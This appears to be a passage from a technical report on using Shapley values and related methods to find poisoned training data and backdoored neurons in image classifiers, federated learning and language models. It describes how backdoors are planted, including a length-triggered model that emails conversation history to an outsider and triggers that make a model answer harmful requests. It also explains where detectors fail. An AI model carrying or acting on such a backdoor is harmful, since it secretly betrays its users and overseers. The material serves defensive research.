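Grouping the examples can reduce the number of models needed. In a set of book reviews by 307,159 Amazon users, the experimenters poisoned 15 users and sorted everyone into 308 groups. The estimator searched first for suspicious groups, then for suspicious users within them. With 1,588 models, it found 60% of the poisoned users at nearly perfect precision. With the same number of models but no grouping, it found none.

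The experimenters also knew k, which helped them choose how many models to train, but a defender has to guess. With too few models, knockoffs keep the precision high, but the method may return almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 test with 20 poisons, retraining about 2,500 models gave a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.8%.

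## Can Shapley values find backdoored neurons or poisoned participants?

A defender can rank training examples only with access to them. Someone who downloads a trained model usually gets just the network, and the server in a federated learning system receives models from participants who don't share their data. In both cases, the defender can still compute Shapley values by treating neurons or input features as the players.

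### Reconstructing a trigger and pruning neurons

ShapPruning, the method in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, reconstructs a likely trigger and then removes the neurons that contribute most to its success. The defender needs access to the network and as few as one clean image per class.

For each class c, a search looks for a pattern T and a mask M, which controls where and how strongly the pattern covers an image a. The altered image is

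a′ = (1 − M) × a + M × T

and the search chooses M and T to minimise

loss(f(a′), c) + λ Σ |M|

The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered image to class c. The second term keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The target class should need the smallest mask, but even a clean network has a class with the smallest mask, so the defender has to decide whether that mask is unusually small. Suppose the median mask size over ten classes is 60, and the five smaller masks have sizes of 55, 52, 50, 45 and 8, which are 5, 8, 10, 15 and 52 below the median. ShapPruning multiplies the median of these distances, 10, by 1.4826 to estimate a standard deviation of about 15. At 95% confidence, a mask is an outlier if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations, or about 29, below the median, so the mask of size 8 is an outlier. The test ignores masks above the median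 because the search sometimes fails to find a small pattern for an ordinary class, and the resulting huge masks caused false alarms.

To estimate the Shapley values, the defender runs permutation sampling backwards, starting with the complete network and removing neurons one at a time in random order. The defender records how far the attack success rate falls at each step and uses two shortcuts to speed up the process.

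With the *discarding threshold*, ShapPruning stops removing neurons in a given order once the attack success rate drops below, say, 20%, which usually happens after a small share of the neurons has been removed. It records nothing for the remaining neurons, whereas truncated Monte Carlo would record zeros. With only 50 orders, those zeros would wrongly lower the estimated Shapley value of a backdoor neuron that happened to come late in a few of them.

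*Epsilon-greedy sampling* focuses on the neurons most likely to be responsible for the backdoor. After 30 random orders, the defender ranks the neurons by their scores so far. The defender then chooses each neuron to remove from the top group with probability 1 − ε and from the rest with probability ε. In the experiments, ε was 0.5 for ten orders and 0.3 for the last ten. In one test, 46 of the 50 neurons this procedure ranked highest were among the top 70 in a reference estimate based on 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for an older sampling method.

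The scores are no longer true Shapley values, since they mostly measure a neuron's effect on a nearly complete network instead of averaging its effect over groups of every size. They may be more useful for pruning, though, because the defender intends to remove only a few neurons.

The table shows results with one clean image per class. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then attack success rate. Fine Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and retrains the network to ignore it.

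| Trigger and data | Before | Fine Pruning | Neural Cleanse | ShapPruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 99.6% | 35.4% / 10.2% | 79.0% / 46.3% | 85.6% / 0.1% |
| Coloured square, traffic signs | 97.0% / 99.6% | 96.3% / 6.2% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 96.9% / 0.5% |
| Pair of glasses, faces | 98.4% / 100% | 90.7% / 0.1% | 98.5% / 64.3% | 95.9% / 0.6% |
| Slight warping, traffic signs | 98.2% / 98.1% | 37.9% / 10.8% | 97.9% / 97.1% | 97.5% / 0.9% |

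ShapPruning brought attack success below 1% in all ten tests, and in seven of them it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The comparison with other methods slightly favors ShapPruning, because those methods were designed for defenders with much more clean data. ShapPruning is also slower than Neural Cleanse. On the traffic signs, it took about 21 minutes, roughly half of them to reconstruct the trigger, while Neural Cleanse took 12.

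In the experiments, removing about 1% of the neurons was enough to stop the attack, while Fine Pruning had to remove about 25%. This is slightly different from the claim in the paper's abstract that the infected neurons make up less than 1% of the network, because a neuron can take part in a backdoor without being essential to it. If the trigger's signal has to pass through a few neurons, removing those few will stop the attack, even if many others respond to the trigger.

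A defender with no clean images can generate substitutes. Many networks store the mean and variance of each layer's activity during training, and the defender can search for images that reproduce those statistics. With these substitutes, pruning neurons based only on their contribution to attack success lowers accuracy too much. So the defender also estimates each neuron's Shapley value for accuracy, and removes neurons that score high for the attack and low for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this cut attack success from 100% to 0.9% and accuracy from 86.5% to 83.0%.

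### If the reconstructed trigger is wrong

ShapPruning works even with a poor copy of the trigger. The reconstructed patterns appeared in roughly the right place but had the wrong shapes and colours. Repeating the pruning with the attacker's real trigger improved accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. ShapPruning also removed backdoors whose trigger differs from image to image, which no single pattern can reproduce. Presumably a copy works as long as it activates the same neurons as the real trigger.

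The experiments don't include a case where the reconstruction fails completely. If no class needs an unusually small mask, the defender will conclude that the network is clean and deploy it with the backdoor. If the search identifies "stop sign" as the target class when the attacker's target is "speed limit", the highest Shapley values may go to neurons that recognise stop signs. Pruning them would damage a legitimate class and could leave the backdoor intact. The same could happen even if the search identifies the right class, if the reconstructed pattern works by resembling a real speed-limit sign.

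Jiyang Guan and Ran He, who had both worked on ShapPruning, later avoided the reconstruction in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, written with Jian Liang. The defender repairs a network already in use, using the attacker's inputs. The defender collects 100 unlabelled inputs, about ten of which carry the trigger, and has to work out which ones.

Their detector, DDP, tests one image at a time. It removes the neurons that the image activates most strongly, except those with high Shapley values for the whole batch, and counts how many of the batch's 100 predictions change. If the image carries the trigger, the removed neurons should include those behind the backdoor, so predictions for the other triggered images also change and the count is higher. The defender then measures attack success on the six images with the highest counts.

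The pruning then works much as it does in ShapPruning without clean data, using the network's original predictions as labels. For accuracy, the defender averages the absolute values of each neuron's contributions, so a neuron that helps in some orders and hurts in others doesn't look unimportant.

The paper also tested what happens when the defender picks the wrong images. Some runs used images chosen at random, and others used images chosen with TeCo, an existing detector that checks how consistently an image's classification survives different kinds of corruption. The table averages results over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

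| Network | How the defender chose the images | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DDP | 92.3%, 89.7% | 88.2%, 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | At random | 92.3%, 83.7% | 88.2%, 65.2% |
| VGG19 | DDP | 89.9%, 87.6% | 85.4%, 2.6% |
| VGG19 | TeCo | 89.9%, 87.5% | 85.4%, 65.6% |

On VGG19, TeCo was no better than guessing at telling triggered images from clean ones. When the defender uses the wrong images, the model loses accuracy and keeps most of the backdoor. A badly wrong trigger reconstruction would probably affect ShapPruning in a similar way, since ShapPruning would also be measuring the payoff on images that have little to do with the attack.

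With DDP's images, ranking neurons by Shapley value worked better on average than ranking them by activation, which takes less compute. With the activation ranking, the attack success rate on ResNet-18 still averaged 16.4%. Three of the seven attacks accounted for most of that average, and activation did slightly better than Shapley values on two others.

The test-time method works only if someone is already attacking the model. When only 1% of inputs carried the trigger, the experimenters pooled 2,000 inputs. Attack success then fell to 5.7%, and accuracy fell to 84.5%. DDP also picks a fixed number of images, so it would flag six even in a batch with no triggers.

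### Comparing the network with a clean copy

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARPEN, a method that adjusts suspicious neurons instead of deleting them. To find these neurons in a backdoored network, SHARPEN runs Deep SHAP on a clean model and the backdoored one, using the same triggered image. The players are the neurons of one layer, and the payoff is the model's output for a class. SHARPEN ranks layers by the average absolute difference between the two models' Shapley values, then ranks neurons within the most suspicious layers in the same way.

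The difference can be positive or negative. In the case study, which used the image classifier VGG16, one high-ranking group of neurons responded to a photograph's main object much less in the backdoored model than in the clean one. SHARPEN therefore finds neurons that have lost their ordinary function as well as those that have started to respond to the trigger. The two fully connected layers near VGG16's output had changed most.

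SHARPEN then searches for better weights for these neurons. It generates batches of random changes, scores them on attack success and clean accuracy, and generates the next batch near the most successful ones. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, this reduced the attack success rate from 97% to about 1%. Adjusting randomly chosen neurons reduced it by only half a percent of its starting value. This is good evidence that the ranking finds neurons that matter. The results were weaker for the photograph classifier. About 13% of attacks with a blended watermark still succeeded, and removing the patch backdoor cut clean accuracy by 11%.

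But a defender who has a clean version of the model could use that instead. The comparison makes most sense for a company that has trained a trusted model further on new, untrusted data and wants to keep what the model learned from that data. The company would still need inputs that contain the trigger. The two models must also share earlier training. Sun and colleagues trained a network on clean data for 100 passes and then for ten more with poison added, so each neuron in the backdoored model had a counterpart in the clean one. If the company trained a new network from scratch on trusted data instead, its 42nd neuron would have no particular relation to the 42nd neuron of the suspicious network.

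### Poisoned participants in federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many participants. Each participant trains it on their own data and sends it back, and the server averages the returned models and starts another round. A participant with poisoned data can therefore influence the shared model, and the server can't check the data for poison because it never sees it.

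The server could compare the models' weights, but Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues pointed out two problems with this in *SHERPA* (2024). Two networks can have quite different weights and still make the same predictions, because a change in one layer can cancel a change in another. An attacker can also copy an honest model and alter only its last layer, which leaves the weights very similar but makes the predictions wrong. *SHERPA* therefore compares the models' SHAP values for the same inputs.

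An earlier method, MOAT, published by Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy in 2021, also uses SHAP values. It converts them into z-scores, which state how many standard deviations a participant's value lies from the average, and flags participants beyond a threshold. This works best when poisoners are rare. Suppose a feature has a SHAP value of 1 in every poisoned model and 0 in every honest one, and a share p of the participants are poisoners. The z-score of a poisoned model is then

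z = √((1 − p) / p)

The poisoners' z-score is 3 when they make up 10% of participants, 1 when they make up half, and 0.5 when they make up 80%. At 80%, the honest models have z-scores of −2, so the server would be more likely to exclude them. Sandeepa and colleagues also object that a suitable threshold is hard to choose in advance and varies with the data. *FedLAD* (2025), which proposes a defence based on linear algebra, makes the same objection.

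SHERPA replaces the threshold on individual values with clustering:

1. The server chooses a few common inputs. They can come from its own data or a generative model, or consist of random numbers or zeros.
2. For each participant's model and each input, it computes a separate map of SHAP values for every class. With 20 participants and ten digits, one input gives 200 maps.
3. It groups the maps with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
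4. It checks whether all the maps in a cluster belong to the same class. If they don't, every map in the cluster adds a point to its participant's suspicion score.
5. It excludes participants whose score is at or above the average, and gives the others less weight the higher their score.

Honest models rely on similar features to recognise a 3, so their maps for "3" should cluster together. A participant who trained on random labels produces muddled maps for every class. In the experiments, these maps formed their own cluster, which contained many classes. SHERPA can detect this mix of classes even when most participants are malicious.

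The table shows its results on handwritten digits with 20 participants, alongside those of MOAT.

| Participants poisoned | SHERPA: poisoners caught | SHERPA: honest participants kept | MOAT: poisoners caught | MOAT: honest participants kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 27% | 77% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 44% | 42% |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

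Sandeepa and colleagues claim that SHERPA classifies up to 98% of participants correctly when 80% of them are poisoned. In that result, it caught every poisoner but wrongly excluded a tenth of the honest participants. MOAT did badly even when poisoners were rare, perhaps because it was designed for targeted poisoning and the main SHERPA experiments use random labels.

Other tests were less favourable. In a separate experiment on the same digits, with half the participants poisoned, SHERPA caught 90% of the poisoned participants. On NSL-KDD, a dataset of network traffic, it caught 98% but excluded 24% of honest participants. Data with only two classes give the clustering less information. In a test on classifying faces as male or female, SHERPA correctly identified 56% of participants as honest or poisoned with one common input, and 94% with five.

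Targeted label changes are harder to assess. Sandeepa and colleagues plot a case in which three of ten participants swapped the labels 1 and 7, and the poisoners' maps for "1" fall among the honest maps for "7". But the published scoring rule gives a point to every map in a mixed cluster. Honest participants have maps in the same two clusters, so they would get the same score as the poisoners. It is unclear from the algorithm how the server would then tell the two groups apart.

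### Why wrong labels are weak evidence about triggers

None of the SHERPA experiments inserts a trigger. The poisoners change labels, usually at random, so their models make mistakes on ordinary inputs, unlike a backdoored model.

The experiment closest to a backdoor attack used the face photographs. Three of ten participants labelled people with black hair as male to learn when black-haired people appeared in other participants' data. This made hair colour act somewhat like a trigger. The attack's success fell from 85% to 32% once the server excluded these participants. That shows the benefit of excluding them, but Sandeepa and colleagues don't report how many of the three poisoners SHERPA identified.

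SHERPA's choice of inputs could hide a real trigger entirely. For example, Gu and colleagues used a corner pixel that is dark in every clean digit as a trigger. If the server computes SHAP values for a clean digit against a background of clean digits, that pixel scores exactly zero in both honest and backdoored models. The backdoor could still be visible if training on the poison had changed how the model uses the rest of the image, but an attacker would want to avoid that.

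Random numbers might be better common inputs, because some would make the corner bright. A backdoored model could then give the corner a high value for the target class. But SHERPA gives points for clusters that mix several classes. If five poisoners used the same trigger and the same target class, say "8", their maps for "8" could form a separate cluster, and none of them would receive a point for it. A single poisoner would be easier to catch, because HDBSCAN puts maps that fit no cluster into one leftover group, which is likely to contain several classes.

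## Do these methods work for language models?

Most of the models described so far classify images, files or network traffic, and they learned from thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples. A large language model learns from billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of this text comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Because the model writes text instead of choosing a class, the attacker can try to make it misbehave in many ways, from producing gibberish to answering dangerous questions it would normally refuse.

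### How 250 documents change the problem

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

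Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

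The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents was enough even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests.

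The figure of 250 won't hold for every attack and model. Making a model output gibberish is a crude goal for an attack, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor. But the result makes the poisoning rate a poor guide to danger, because a developer who collects more clean text lowers the rate without necessarily weakening the attack.

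Even a detector with a low false positive rate would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. A training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents, if they average 1,680 tokens each as the poisoned ones do. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the upper limit reported for MDR on malware, would return about 155,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer could delete all of these with little loss, but nobody could read them all to find out whether an attack had taken place.

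Since the attack failed with 100 documents, removing 150 of the 250 might be enough to stop it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the developer would have to remove 96% of them to get down to 100.

Valuing each document by retraining is infeasible at this scale. The regression estimator described earlier needed about 12,500 models to find roughly half of 50 poisoned images among 50,000, and the number of models grows as k log N for k poisoned examples among N. If the same proportions held, finding 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would take roughly 110,000 models, each trained on a large part of the 260 billion tokens. Treating each website as one player would reduce N, but each model would still have to be trained from scratch. The developer would also need an example of the triggered behaviour to use as the payoff, and each poisoned document would receive about 1/250 of the credit.

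These methods are more practical for fine-tuning datasets, which often contain only thousands of examples. Attributing an output to the tokens of a single prompt takes even less computation because it requires no retraining.

### When the trigger is a word

A defender can apply Shapley values to a prompt by treating its tokens as the players and the model's score for a class as the payoff. For a model that writes text, the payoff can be the log-probability of a particular response. A rare word that overrides the rest of the prompt should then receive most of the credit, while the tokens of a trigger phrase would share it.

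In a small demonstration in *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a news classifier to choose the attacker's class whenever an article began with the meaningless token "cf". They then applied integrated gradients, the Shapley-related method that Kiourti and colleagues used to define their scores for images. In the example they show, most of the credit went to "cf".

The nearest relative of SHAP that researchers have tested as a defence for language models is X-GRAAD, which Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, designed for text classifiers. X-GRAAD is not a Shapley method. It never compares the model's output across groups of tokens, and its scores don't add up to a change in the output. It relies on two quantities that are cheap to compute during classification:

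- Attention is the weight that a network gives to each token when it processes the others. X-GRAAD averages the weights over all layers, adds up what each token receives, and subtracts the average for the sentence.
- The gradient measures how sensitive the predicted class's score is to a small change in the token. X-GRAAD divides its size by the average for the sentence.

It then multiplies the two results, which filters out tokens that receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the prediction. The average attention received is always 1, because each token distributes a total weight of 1. If a trigger receives attention of 3 and has a gradient four times the average, its score is (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. A punctuation mark that also receives attention of 3 but has a gradient a tenth of the average scores (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2.

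X-GRAAD scores each sentence by its highest token score. The defender sets a threshold at a high percentile of the scores for a set of clean sentences. If a new sentence scores above the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in its highest-scoring token and classifies the sentence again. A false alarm usually does little harm, since a sentence with one misspelled word normally keeps its meaning.

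Das and colleagues tested this method on three text classifiers, BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, with three kinds of attack. They report that it reduced attack success significantly more than existing defences while preserving accuracy on clean text. This supports the idea that word triggers stand out in token scores. But their threat model assumes that triggers are short, rare words such as "cf" and "mb", which are the easiest to find this way. The models they tested also assign labels instead of writing answers.

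### When the trigger is the length of the text

The main attack in *MetaBackdoor* activates the backdoor when the input reaches a certain length, such as 90 tokens, without any trigger word. The attacker collects or writes natural texts of at least that length and gives them the target label. Ninety such examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91%, and more examples raised it to nearly 100%.

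Language models can learn this condition because they encode each token's position in the sequence; otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Wen and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing the recorded positions but not the words. For articles of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, the model chose the target class 24% of the time, about as often as that class really occurred. The figure rose to 82% when they doubled the spacing between the recorded positions, and to 100% when they tripled it.

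No particular token caused these changes, so token scores can't single one out. Suppose an article has 100 tokens and the backdoor activates at 90 tokens. If "absent" means deleted, the payoff rises by 1 when the 90th token is added, whichever token that is. By symmetry, each token receives 0.01. If "absent" means replaced by a neutral word, the length never changes and the backdoor adds zero to every token's score. The defender would see a small, equal addition to every token's ordinary score in the first case and no change in the second.

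When Wen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to one of these inputs, the method spread the credit over the tokens around and after the length boundary. This might give a defender a hint if it recurred at the same position in many texts. Wen and colleagues presented this result only as a qualitative check and did not build a detector from it.

Deleting suspicious words doesn't help much either. ONION, an older defence, removes words to which a language model assigns low probability. At its most aggressive setting, it still left attack success at 90.5%. The small reduction came from shortening the texts from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which put some of them below the threshold.

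Length triggers are easy to test for if a defender thinks of them. Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with similar meanings but different lengths, then checking for abrupt changes in the model's behaviour. Shapley values can assign credit to length only if it is included as one of the players.

A length trigger also works when the attacker isn't the one using the model. Wen and colleagues trained a model to send the conversation history to an outside email address once the conversation was long enough. In simulated conversations of at least 700 tokens, it produced the email command with the correct contents in 75% of trials, although the user had typed nothing unusual.

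### From a bad answer back to its training examples

If the prompt gives no clue, a defender can try to trace the model's answer back to the training data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this called RepT. They consider Data Shapley computationally infeasible for language models because it requires retraining, so RepT looks for training examples whose internal representations in the network resemble those of the bad answer.

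RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers. The first is the network's internal representation of the prompt at its last token. The second is a gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the representation would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the lists and ranks the training examples by how closely they match the lists for the bad answer.

For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 instruction-response pairs. They poisoned 5% of them by putting "TY" before the instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three language models on this data, and the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked examples that was poisoned. LESS, which compares the effects of examples on the model's parameters, did best among six older gradient-based methods on most measures.

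| Model | RepT, top 10 | RepT, top 250 | LESS, top 10 | LESS, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99.8% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 99.7% | 24.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.9% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

Picking examples at random would give 5%, so LESS was hardly better than chance beyond the first few examples. The data contained 250 poisoned examples, so the figures for RepT's top 250 are also the share of all poisoned examples it found. On average, it missed at most one.

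These are excellent results, but RepT, like the regression estimator, starts from a known bad output. The defender also has to decide how far down the ranking to go without knowing that there are 250 poisoned examples.

The test favoured a method based on resemblance. Every poisoned prompt began with "TY", as did the prompt that produced the bad answer, and the poisoned responses had all been changed in the same way. Li and colleagues could have made the test harder by adding decoys that began with "TY" but had ordinary responses. If RepT ranked the decoys as highly as the poisoned examples, it would be matching the trigger without identifying which examples taught the model to misbehave.

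RepT can also score the tokens of a training example. In one case, a model had learned to give "Na" as the symbol for silver, and RepT highlighted "Na" in the false training answers. But these scores are based on gradients for the response, and a backdoor trigger is usually in the prompt, so they are better suited to showing what the model learned to say than to finding the trigger.

### A Shapley method that fits the scale

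*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by putting examples in the prompt. Language models can imitate examples in the prompt, so one can measure an example's usefulness by placing it before a similar question.

For each record in a dataset, their method finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts. It then measures how much each of these neighbours changes the probability of the recorded response:

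Δ(i, j) = log P(response i | example j, prompt i) − log P(response i | prompt i)

A strongly negative value means that example j makes response i less likely, which suggests that the two records contradict each other. The method averages the values for how much a record helps its neighbours and how much they help it.

In Shapley terms, the players are the neighbours and the payoff is the log-probability of the response. Δ is a neighbour's contribution when it joins an empty group. A full Shapley value also averages in the neighbour's contributions to larger groups, but the method computes only Δ, the first term. Song and colleagues checked this shortcut on 200 records by sampling random orders of the 15 neighbours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.66. The correlation between two halves of the sampled estimate was only slightly higher, at 0.73, so the shortcut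 loses little. The shortcut takes 16 model runs per record, compared with 301 for sampling.

KNN-Shapley did much worse. Its correlation with the sampled values was 0.0003, because matching labels are weak evidence that one written answer helps a model write another.

The short computing time makes it possible to score a whole fine-tuning dataset. Song and colleagues processed 160,800 pairs of responses, each labelled with the response a human preferred, in 9.7 hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that retraining the model 100 times would take 2,600 hours, and 100 runs would be far too few to value each pair separately.

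They used the scores to find annotation errors, such as rewarding invented citations or preferring a harmful answer to a safe refusal. Another language model judged 32% of the 8,500 most suspicious preference pairs to be wrongly labelled, compared with 15% of randomly chosen pairs. None of the experiments involved a planted trigger.

Some backdoor poison might look like an annotation error. Souly and colleagues, for example, paired harmful questions with refusals, but gave harmful answers when the question contained the trigger. The in-context method could flag those answers because they contradict neighbouring records. As with KNN-Shapley on images, it would then be detecting a mismatch rather than the trigger. Poison with a plausible response would be harder to find. The method also protects records with unusual prompts from deletion, so poison on a rare topic could remain in the data.

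No published study appears to have tested a Shapley-based detector on a backdoored language model that generates text. The closest experiment, described earlier, used the regression estimator to search for poisoned Amazon reviews, but the task was classification.

### When clean data makes the poison work

A score for each training example is useful only if the example has roughly the same effect in any training set. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that has no effect until someone adds clean data.

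They instructed a language model to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists, without the instruction, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The model fine-tuned on the combined data answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

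The longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poison alone for just as many steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4%. Clean data also strengthened the backdoor in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the network classify 9.8% of test images of those four digits as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

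Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the training data which of them goes with German answers. The regression then attributes most of the effect to the task, and the language model doesn't answer in German when Michael asks for something else. In clean lists, the task occurs without German answers, which leaves the name as the explanation.

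Given this result, Shapley values assign half the credit for the backdoor to harmless data. If the 5,000 poisoned lists are one player, the 100,000 clean lists are another, and the payoff is the rate of German answers to Michael, then either player alone achieves 0% and together they achieve 72%. Whichever joins second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 36 percentage points.

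The poison would still stand out if each share were spread evenly over its examples, because its 36 points would be split among 5,000 examples and the other 36 among 100,000. Valuing each list individually would give different numbers, but the clean lists would still get some of the credit as long as adding them strengthened the backdoor. Shapley values can therefore capture this effect if they are computed on the whole mixture.

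These methods fail if the defender computes Shapley values for the poisoned part separately from the rest of the training data. Suppose a company buys the 5,000 lists from a supplier and checks them before use. Training on any subset of the lists produces 0% German, so every list has a Shapley value of zero. The company then combines the lists with its own clean data and gets a backdoored model. Clarke and colleagues conclude that any safety check that audits or filters a dataset in isolation can fail in the same way.

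Estimators that use only small groups have a similar weakness. The first term of the Shapley formula is an example's contribution to an empty group, which would be zero for every list here. Song and colleagues compute that term for examples in a prompt, not in training, so this case doesn't refute their method, but it shows the kind of interaction that a first-order score omits. RepT avoids this problem because it works on a model trained on the full mixture. It would still have to connect a German answer with lists of numbers, which is much harder than matching responses that share a tone.

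### Auditors who have only the model

All the methods that score training examples need the training data, which auditors often don't have. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, or that the auditor may be examining a model someone else has published. They assume that the auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no clean copy of the model for comparison and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

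*ToxScreen* provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing methods under these conditions. An auditor could still compute Shapley values for tokens or neurons, but would first need a triggered prompt. For images, ShapPruning reconstructs a trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried three comparable searches on language models, using gradients to find a string that causes the unwanted behaviour, and none recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which make a model answer harmful requests without using the backdoor. Ranking neurons by their contribution to such a jailbreak could lead the auditor to remove the wrong ones.

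A much simpler search worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor was effective. However, they had put the trigger in the list of candidates themselves. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, which would take millions of responses, but not every five-token phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 of them.

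Some of the *ToxScreen* models have no inserted trigger. Models in one group write negatively about a famous person whenever the conversation concerns that person. One prompt asks about Tesla's factories, and the answer criticises the company's owner, whom the prompt never mentions. Token attribution would probably give the credit to words such as "Tesla", but a clean model's answer would depend on those words too.

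## How are the detectors tested, and how do they compare with others?

Researchers test detectors on datasets they have poisoned themselves, because they then know which examples a detector should find. A company that buys a dataset doesn't know this, so it can't tell whether a detector has found them all. For methods that clean training data, such as MDR, researchers usually remove the data the detector flags, then measure accuracy on clean inputs and how often the attack succeeds. They use the same two measures for methods that repair a finished network, which don't remove any data.

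### The standard test

A complete test has six steps:

1. Poison a known dataset and record which examples carry the trigger.
2. Train a model on it and confirm that the backdoor works.
3. Run the detector without showing it the record.
4. Remove everything the detector flags.
5. Train a new model on the remaining data.
6. Measure the new model's clean accuracy and attack success rate, and compare both with those of a model that has never seen any poison.

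An experiment in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) shows why the last comparison matters. The experimenters marked some CIFAR-10 images and falsely labelled them "cat". Their detector removed every poisoned image, yet the retrained model still classified 8.3% of images with the mark as cats. A model trained on clean data made the same mistake 8.0% of the time, so the 8.3% is little evidence that the backdoor survived.

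Five measures come out of such a test. A useless detector can get a perfect score on any one of them.

| Measure | What it is | How a useless detector can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Poison recall | Share of poisoned examples that the detector flags | Flag everything |
| False positive rate | Share of clean examples that it flags | Flag nothing |
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned | Flag one obviously poisoned example |
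| Clean accuracy after removal | Share of clean test inputs that the retrained model classifies correctly | Remove nothing |
| Attack success after retraining | Share of triggered test inputs that the retrained model assigns to the target class | Remove the whole target class |

Papers don't always use these names. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls poison recall "detection accuracy", which could also mean the share of all examples a detector classifies correctly. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a detector that flags nothing classifies 99% of the examples correctly but has a poison recall of zero.

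In malware research, "false positive rate" can mean the share of clean training files that a poison detector flags, or the share of harmless programs that the deployed classifier labels malicious. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues report the second. The two rates can't be compared, because a defence might discard many clean training files without increasing the classifier's false positives.

Poison recall doesn't show whether the backdoor survives, because that depends on how many poisoned examples remain and how many the attack needs. The only way to find out is to retrain the model. In another test from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the poison made up 5% of the "bird" class, or about 250 images, and the detector missed 57 of them. After retraining, the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, against 1.2% for a clean model. But one of the CIFAR-10 backdoors used to test the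 regression estimator still worked with about 25 poisoned images, so a detector that missed 57 would not have stopped it.

### Rare poison and false alarms

The table shows what a detector with a poison recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag in a dataset of 100,000 examples.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
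| 1% | 950 of 1,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 | 2,930 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 2,093 | 4.5% |
| None | 0 | 2,000 of 100,000 | 2,000 | 0% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, but its precision falls because there is less poison to find. With a poisoning rate p, a recall r and a false positive rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

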